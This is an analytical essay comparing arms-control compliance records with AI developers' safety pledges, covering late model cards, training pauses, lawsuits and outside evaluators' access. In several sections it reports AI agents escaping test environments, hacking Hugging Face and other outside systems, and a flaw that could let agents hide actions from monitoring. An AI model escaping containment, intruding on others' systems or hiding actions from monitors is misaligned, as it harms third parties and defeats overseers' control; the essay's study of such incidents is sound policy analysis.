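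Koch and colleagues concede that their four cases might be called a "skewed sample", since all involve non-compliance, but reply that agreements nobody ever violated are "rare indeed". Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the objection. To learn whether authoritarian rule or high stakes lead to cheating, a researcher has to know how often authoritarian governments with high stakes keep their promises, and a researcher can't learn that from four violations. Podvig and Woolf also chose their three disputes as illustrations and say they are only a subset.

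The cases in the table above have a similar bias. Each became well documented because somebody raised an alarm or uncovered a programme. If the table included every state that was late in answering the IAEA in 2012, it would show dozens more false alarms. Undiscovered programmes distort the record in the opposite direction, because the states running them are counted as compliant. A sound study would follow every treaty member for twenty years after its first recorded lapse, but this is hard to do because the agency keeps its detailed safeguards reports secret.

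### How the response changes the outcome

Other governments' reactions to a breach affect whether a major defection follows. American pressure, for example, ended South Korea's effort to acquire a bomb in the 1970s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states show the same warning sign and six of them would build a banned weapon if left alone. Foreign pressure stops four. Historians later count two defectors in ten and conclude that the sign was weak, although six would have defected without the pressure.

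A response can also make matters worse, as the American reaction to North Korea's suspected enrichment plant did in 2002. That reaction was part of the cause of the later nuclear test, so someone who sees only the suspected plant and the test may wrongly conclude that the breach predicted the bomb.

Similar pressure does not always have the same effect. Koch and colleagues report that Germany met most Allied demands in 1920, when the Allies threatened to occupy more of its territory, and that its breaches multiplied after the inspectors left. They judge the 1998 American and British air strikes on Iraq counterproductive because Iraq cooperated less afterwards, whereas the threat of a full invasion in November 2002 brought more cooperation. Failing to apply pressure also has effects. In June 1935, three months after Hitler renounced the Versailles limits, Britain signed a naval agreement that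 let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. The following March, German troops entered the Rhineland, the border region that the Versailles treaty had closed to them.

The best evidence of what a party would do if left alone is what it did before anyone accused it. That evidence is rarely available in time. In the Soviet biological programme and in Iraq before 1991, most of it came later, from defectors, captured documents and inspectors with far greater access than the original treaties allowed.

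## AI developers' small lapses and their costly decisions so far

Most of the safety pledges that AI developers have made since 2023 cost little to keep, such as a promise to publish a report on each new model. A developer reaches a costly threshold when keeping a pledge would be expensive, for example because it would have to delay or withhold a model. Several developers reached such thresholds in 2026, so it is now possible to compare how they handled inexpensive and expensive pledges.

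### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories agreed to test their models for dangerous flaws, share information about risks, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

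A summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced a stronger promise. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 companies signed on the first day, and the number later rose to 20. They agreed to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable and to explain what they would do if they reached it. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

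In these frameworks, the companies name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards for models that have them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and promises safeguards for a Critical model during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI therefore writes the rule, tests whether a model has triggered it, and judges whether its own response is good enough.

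Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about their compliance. This gives a voluntary pledge some legal force, but a company can still rewrite its framework, while a state usually needs the other parties' consent to change a treaty. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI argued the law should go further, and that an expert suggested stricter rules might also protect the company's lead over competitors.

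### Scoring the cheap promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

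A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, but the company may have kept it without publishing any. Only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security that could help thieves. The researchers used only what the companies disclosed, not leaks or press reports, so their method could not have found a breach that a company was hiding. IAEA inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq before 1991.

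The Seoul deadline is easier to assess because a company either published a framework or did not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not, including the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI. That 40 per cent is about the share of states that failed to answer the IAEA on time in 2012, so this lapse is also too common to reveal much about intent. Missing the deadline matters most for a developer whose models are near a dangerous threshold.

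Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a company follows the framework it has published. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. They found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning each commitment into specific procedures that a reviewer can test, as auditors already do in finance.

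The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies more broadly. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that the scores combine risk assessment with governance, transparency and other subjects, so they are a poor measure of promise-keeping alone. The ranking can also change quickly. Since the previous edition, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth.

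### Lapses by individual developers

The best-known lapses are late or missing safety reports, which developers usually call model cards or system cards. The table separates documented lapses from those that critics only allege.

| Developer | Lapse | Company's explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental | Delay established; breach disputed |
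| OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card | The model was not at the frontier | Omission established; breach disputed |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-4o too early in May 2024, despite internal warnings | It did not cut corners on safety | Alleged in lawsuits |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards its framework required | The framework did not require them for this model | Alleged under SB 53; no public ruling |
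| xAI | Published only a draft framework by the Seoul deadline, then missed its own date of May 2025 for the final version, which came out in August | None widely reported | Established |
| xAI | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August | None widely reported | Established |
| Anthropic | Finished a round of safety tests a few days late in 2024 | It admitted the lapse and called the risk minimal | Established |
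| Meta | Showed no public evidence of protecting model weights by the end of 2024 | None needed: it had not promised to publish this | No breach shown |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that xAI had only a draft safety framework in early 2025, when most of its main competitors had published full ones. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that plaintiffs who say GPT-4o harmed them or their relatives filed seven lawsuits in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI knew the model was "dangerously sycophantic".

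The established lapses in the table are mostly delays of weeks or months. A late safety report doesn't give a developer any dangerous capability, but it leaves customers and outside researchers without the information when they most need it. A developer that publishes its own small failures is easier to trust than one whose failures nobody can check, though Anthropic's outright admission of a breach may make its lapse look the worst.

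The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation is the most important of the disputed ones because it could become the first test of SB 53, California's AI safety law. This coding model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on such models, meant to stop them from deceiving their operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

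OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive test for this ability, so it had relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on measures of independent work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the wording was clear. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

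Like the SALT II dispute over encrypted missile data, this one is about unclear wording. But two rival governments negotiated SALT II, whereas OpenAI wrote its framework alone and could have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he said the law only requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it, and change it openly when necessary.

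### OpenAI's pauses

Five months later, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July and stopped running its advanced models on any research task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each task before letting it resume.

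On 7 August OpenAI reached a threshold in its own framework. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

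Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the pause as keeping a commitment to step in when a model's abilities outpaced the company's safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

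In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. Some escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used.

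Outsiders have checked only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

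The press also reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. This may have been OpenAI's most expensive decision, since it gave up the sales of a finished model, which a two-week pause would only have delayed.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, so this case may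 not resolve the February allegation.

No court has ruled on these claims. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replies that the state has singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack.

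OpenAI confirmed part of the state's account in its August statement, acknowledging that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It is less clear that this broke the framework. OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the attack and that it had rated its earlier models no higher than High. The framework's general promise for High models concerns deployment, and the attack happened during testing. If OpenAI's account is right, the worst known failure of control at an AI company may have happened mostly outside the pledge that outsiders had been watching.

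The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. In the treaty cases, refused access was usually more informative than a late report, but a company facing lawsuits has ordinary legal reasons to disclose as little as it can.

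### Anthropic, Meta and the others

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It had not yet had to decide whether to keep that promise. It reasoned that a pause by one careful company would do little good if its competitors carried on. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

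Anthropic's change to its pledge was closer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty than to secret cheating, because Anthropic announced it and the pledge had always been voluntary. But the change removed Anthropic's most demanding promise. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties applies here, because keeping an easier pledge reveals less about what a company would do under a harder one.

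Anthropic acted more cautiously after the revision than the revision might suggest. It gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, instead of selling it to everyone. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended this access in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It also describes a "federal suspension" of a later model, Mythos 5, so that interruption was probably not due to Anthropic's own policy. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, about a month after it had reported that its models had broken into outside systems during tests.

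Meta has made one known decision of this kind. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, PYMNTS had run the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. No comparable pause or delay by Google DeepMind or xAI has been widely reported, which could mean that they never reached a threshold that called for one, or that they reached one and carried on.

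### Did the developers with more lapses behave worse?

| Developer | Small promises | Retreat or failure when the cost was high | Restraint when the cost was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One admitted delay; best index grade | Dropped its pledge to pause | Limited access to Mythos Preview; paused some training |
| OpenAI | Top White House score; one missing report; several disputed lapses | Lost control of agents during testing; weakened its pause pledge | Paused training twice; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
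| Google DeepMind | One late report | Weakened its pause pledge | None widely reported |
| Meta | No public evidence on weight security | Weakened its pause pledge | Delayed a Muse model |
| xAI | Late framework and late report; failing index grade | None established | None widely reported |

The table shows no clear relationship between developers' small lapses and their decisions when safety requires major sacrifices. Anthropic has one of the best records on small promises, yet it openly gave up its most demanding promise. xAI has the clearest record of missed deadlines, but nobody outside the company knows how it behaves when the sacrifices are large. OpenAI has the most disputed lapses and has also made the most visible sacrifices.

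OpenAI could count as evidence for either side, and moving it from one side to the other would reverse the result. Someone who thinks small breaches predict large ones could point out that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards meant to stop a model from going rogue, and that other OpenAI models went rogue five months later. This is the closest match in the AI record between an early lapse and a later failure. But the lapse involved a released product, the failure occurred in a testing environment, and the February allegation remains disputed. Someone who thinks the lapses mean little could point to the pauses.

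Even a perfect match would prove little with only five developers. Suppose the two with the worst records on small promises also behaved worst later, when doing the right thing required a large sacrifice. Five developers form ten possible pairs, so the same pair would rank worst both times with a one in ten chance if the two kinds of conduct were unrelated.

The comparison also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI looks both worse and better than its competitors partly because more is known about it. It has published long accounts of its failures and attracted more lawsuits and press attention. A developer that trained a dangerous model without safeguards and kept quiet would have an empty row in the table. Developers also decide for themselves when their models have reached a threshold, so a company could avoid a costly decision by giving its model a lower rating.

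None of the recorded pauses tested the full Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all. One of OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and the other lasted 11 days. A company that accepts a short delay may still refuse to cancel a model it has spent heavily on.

Most of the pauses followed public failures, which is the hardest problem with treating them as evidence that developers keep their pledges. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack as one of its two reasons for slowing down in August, and an escape led directly to the September pause. Customers, investors and governments were watching by then. Fifteen states joined in demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California served a subpoena in September. A company that cared nothing for its pledge might also have paused,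 either to limit the damage or because its own systems were no longer secure. OpenAI's 7 August decision on Astra is better evidence because it followed from internal tests and did what the framework required, but it came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

This objection applies less to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview, which began before the summer's incidents. But Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, so the restrictions are weak evidence that the promise caused the restraint. The company may have worried about misuse whatever its policy required, and a limited release can also benefit it commercially by winning large customers and the goodwill of governments.

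## How far the arms control findings apply to AI developers

Arms control treaties have a much longer record than AI developers' pledges, and some signs in that record were more informative about major defection than others. The more informative signs help in judging AI companies only if outsiders can observe them at those companies.

### Looking for the same signs

Concealment was a fairly good sign that a state had broken a rule on purpose. It is harder to recognise at an AI company, which keeps most of its research secret for ordinary commercial reasons. Outsiders usually need help from someone who has seen both the public and private accounts. METR had seen both versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*,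 reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that describing the speedup as roughly two would have told readers more.

This was a mild case. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and it gave METR the private version. A company with a serious breach to hide would probably not have shared it.

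Refusal of access was the most informative sign in the nuclear cases, and outsiders can now sometimes observe it at AI companies because evaluators have begun to publish their terms. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will show them source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them.

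Even so, OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are narrower than its promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

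These restrictions are weak evidence of bad intent, because OpenAI has trade secrets and unreleased models to protect. Counting refusals would also make a developer that has never invited an evaluator look better than OpenAI, because it has refused nobody. A state with a safeguards agreement can't look better by not inviting inspectors, because the agreement gives them a right to enter.

Outsiders can usually tell whether a lapse concerns a dangerous capability. xAI's late report on Grok 4 kept information from the public for a few weeks. OpenAI's alleged failure to apply safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex concerned deception and sabotage, so it matters more if the allegation is true. But the treaty cases suggest that observers should also ask whether a lapse has an ordinary explanation, which is much harder to check at a software company. Visitors to Krasnoyarsk could learn much about the radar's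 purpose by looking at the building, but outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI's staff believed, when they released GPT-5.3-Codex, that it was too limited to need the safeguards.

Self-disclosure is public by definition, though outsiders can't know how much a company has left out. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, and that METR began to investigate. An outside check makes the disclosure more valuable, as it did when inspectors interviewed South Korea's scientists. But the organisations might have discovered the intrusions themselves, so Anthropic may have had little to gain from silence.

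### Where the comparison is weak

A state that wants to escape a treaty has to cheat or withdraw, and lawful withdrawal usually requires months of notice. A company can rewrite its own pledge in a day. A company that reaches a threshold where its pledge is hard to keep may therefore defect by lawfully revising the pledge, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

A company can also let a weaker pledge replace a stronger one without saying so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI linked its four agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that leading AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the agreements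 and hopes they will lead to fuller access.

Small breaches are poor predictors of revisions of this kind, as they were of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. An outsider may learn more from what a company's executives say about the burden of a pledge, and about competitors who have not made it, than from a late safety report.

No inspectorate has a standing right to enter AI companies. The United States and the Soviet Union managed without one too. Their treaties set up joint commissions, and each government judged the other's compliance for itself, as Podvig and Woolf explain. But the two governments could watch each other by satellite, and the public has no comparable way to watch a training run. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at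 all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Competition changes the stakes faster in AI than it did in arms control. A large radar took years to build. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A pause that would do little harm to a company's position in spring could lose it the lead by autumn. A company's restraint at one threshold is therefore weaker evidence of what it will do at the next than Russia's years of compliance with START were of what it did later.

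AI developers may find it harder to keep secrets than the Soviet biological programme did. That programme had been expanding for about 17 years when Pasechnik defected, whereas an AI researcher can resign and publish a warning on the same day. Employees still take a risk when they talk to outsiders. In October OpenAI fired three employees and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, and if he is right, their silence is less reassuring than it used to be.

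Companies also answer to courts and investors. California can subpoena OpenAI's records, and Anthropic was preparing in November to sell shares to the public, which would require it to tell investors about serious risks. Both pressures can expose a breach, but lawyers may also advise a company to say little, and investors may punish it for an expensive pause. A company's silence or haste is therefore weaker evidence of contempt for its safety pledge.

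### Where the comparison holds

In other respects AI developers closely resemble the states in the treaty cases. Each developer fears that its competitors will gain from its restraint. Most of the developers' early pledges required little of them, so a good record of keeping those pledges is weak evidence that they would keep more demanding ones. Downs and colleagues made a similar argument about shallow treaties.

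AI companies also have secrets that an inspection might expose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

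In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a study of this conflict between verification and secrecy. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Verification requires closer inspection when the uses look alike, and that inspection exposes unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

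| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles: states had several workable ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: states reached almost no agreements |

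States tolerate nuclear inspections partly because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be hard to inspect, like anti-satellite and cyber weapons, because military and civilian systems will probably look the same from outside, and access to their inner workings could reveal secrets in many other fields. They conclude that attempts to limit military AI by treaty will face insurmountable problems. They suggest rules on how states use the technology instead, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

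Their theory is about rival states and applies only partly to companies. An AI developer's evaluator doesn't have to be a competitor. METR sells no models, so Anthropic can show METR things it would never show OpenAI. But when METR publishes its findings, it has to leave out evidence that readers would need to check them. Distinguishing harmless from dangerous uses is about as hard with AI as with weapons technology. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both defenders and attackers, so training it on computer code reveals as little about the developer's intentions as a civilian enrichment plant reveals about a state's.

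Researchers disagree about how useful arms control verification is for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework partly on the IAEA's practice of checking that declarations are correct and complete. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often replace them. They add that governments could use the same methods to regulate companies.

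*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical, because arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that where formal verification looks intractable, scholars turn instead to softer lessons from nuclear arms control about norms, transparency measures and communities of experts.

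The optimists and the sceptics may both be right, because they want to verify different things. Inspectors in a data centre could probably confirm that a company had stopped a large training run, much as satellites counted missile launchers. But the inspectors could not tell whether the safeguards the company added during the pause were good enough.

### Who could supply better evidence

METR's arrangement with Anthropic currently gives evaluators the most freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring in independent evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's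 risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of separate work, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that well-informed outsiders held this view.

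OpenAI's agreements are more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

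Transluce will also report which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. If other evaluators did the same, outsiders could compile figures that nobody has now on how often developers refuse access and whether those that refuse later abandon their pledges.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which weakens the evidence. One evaluator, METR, relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay another, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter.

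Laws could produce evidence that depends less on an invitation.

| Arrangement | How far it is in force | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Under way since October 2026 | Findings that Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Agreements announced in November 2026 | Narrower findings, and Transluce's list of refused requests |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Whether a company answers, if the Commission makes this public |
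| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety plans, and whether a company reports serious incidents |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Begins in 2028 | Results of audits that a company cannot simply decline |

A company that ignored the European Commission would risk a fine, so doing that would be a stronger sign than signing a narrow contract with a private evaluator, which breaks no law. But officials have to use such powers before anyone can learn from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has ever carried one out.

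### Two hypothetical developers

Suppose one developer publishes its safety reports weeks late but gives outside evaluators the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, while another publishes every report on time but gives outside evaluators no access. Both have promised to withhold any model that proves too dangerous. An outsider wants to know which developer is more likely to break or drop that promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

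All the figures here are invented. Assume that each developer starts with a 20 per cent chance of going back on its promise, or odds of 1:4. Half of the developers that will go back on it publish late, and so do 40 per cent of those that will keep it. Lateness then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and punctuality one of 0.83. Assume also that 60 per cent of future promise-breakers shut evaluators out, against 20 per cent of promise-keepers. Refusing access then has a ratio of 3, and allowing it a ratio of 0.5. If lateness and access are independent within each group, the ratios multiply:

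late but open: 1/4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.16, or a chance of about 14 per cent

punctual but closed: 1/4 × 0.83 × 3 = 0.63, or a chance of about 38 per cent

The answer depends heavily on how many trustworthy developers also refuse access.

| Share refusing access, promise-breakers against promise-keepers | Late but open | Punctual but closed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 5%, as in one of the earlier estimates for nuclear safeguards | 6% | 77% |
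| 60% against 20% | 14% | 38% |
| 60% against 50% | 20% | 20% |

Applying the safeguards figures to AI companies would lead to overconfident conclusions, because most of these companies have no duty to let outsiders in and have commercial reasons not to. Before September 2026 the bottom row was probably closer to the truth, because developers normally had no evaluators working inside the company. The middle row is a reasonable guess for a developer that still doesn't let evaluators in after its main competitors have done so.

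On that guess, the late but open developer deserves more trust than the punctual but closed one. It would deserve less if it let evaluators see only what it had selected, or if its late reports were always about its most dangerous models. Evaluators with METR's terms could tell the public about either problem. The punctual but closed developer may be protecting trade secrets. A government or a large customer could test that explanation by proposing an evaluator with no commercial ties to any developer and letting the company redact confidential details. If the company still refused, trade secrets would be a much weaker explanation, and the estimate should move towards the 77 per cent in the top row.
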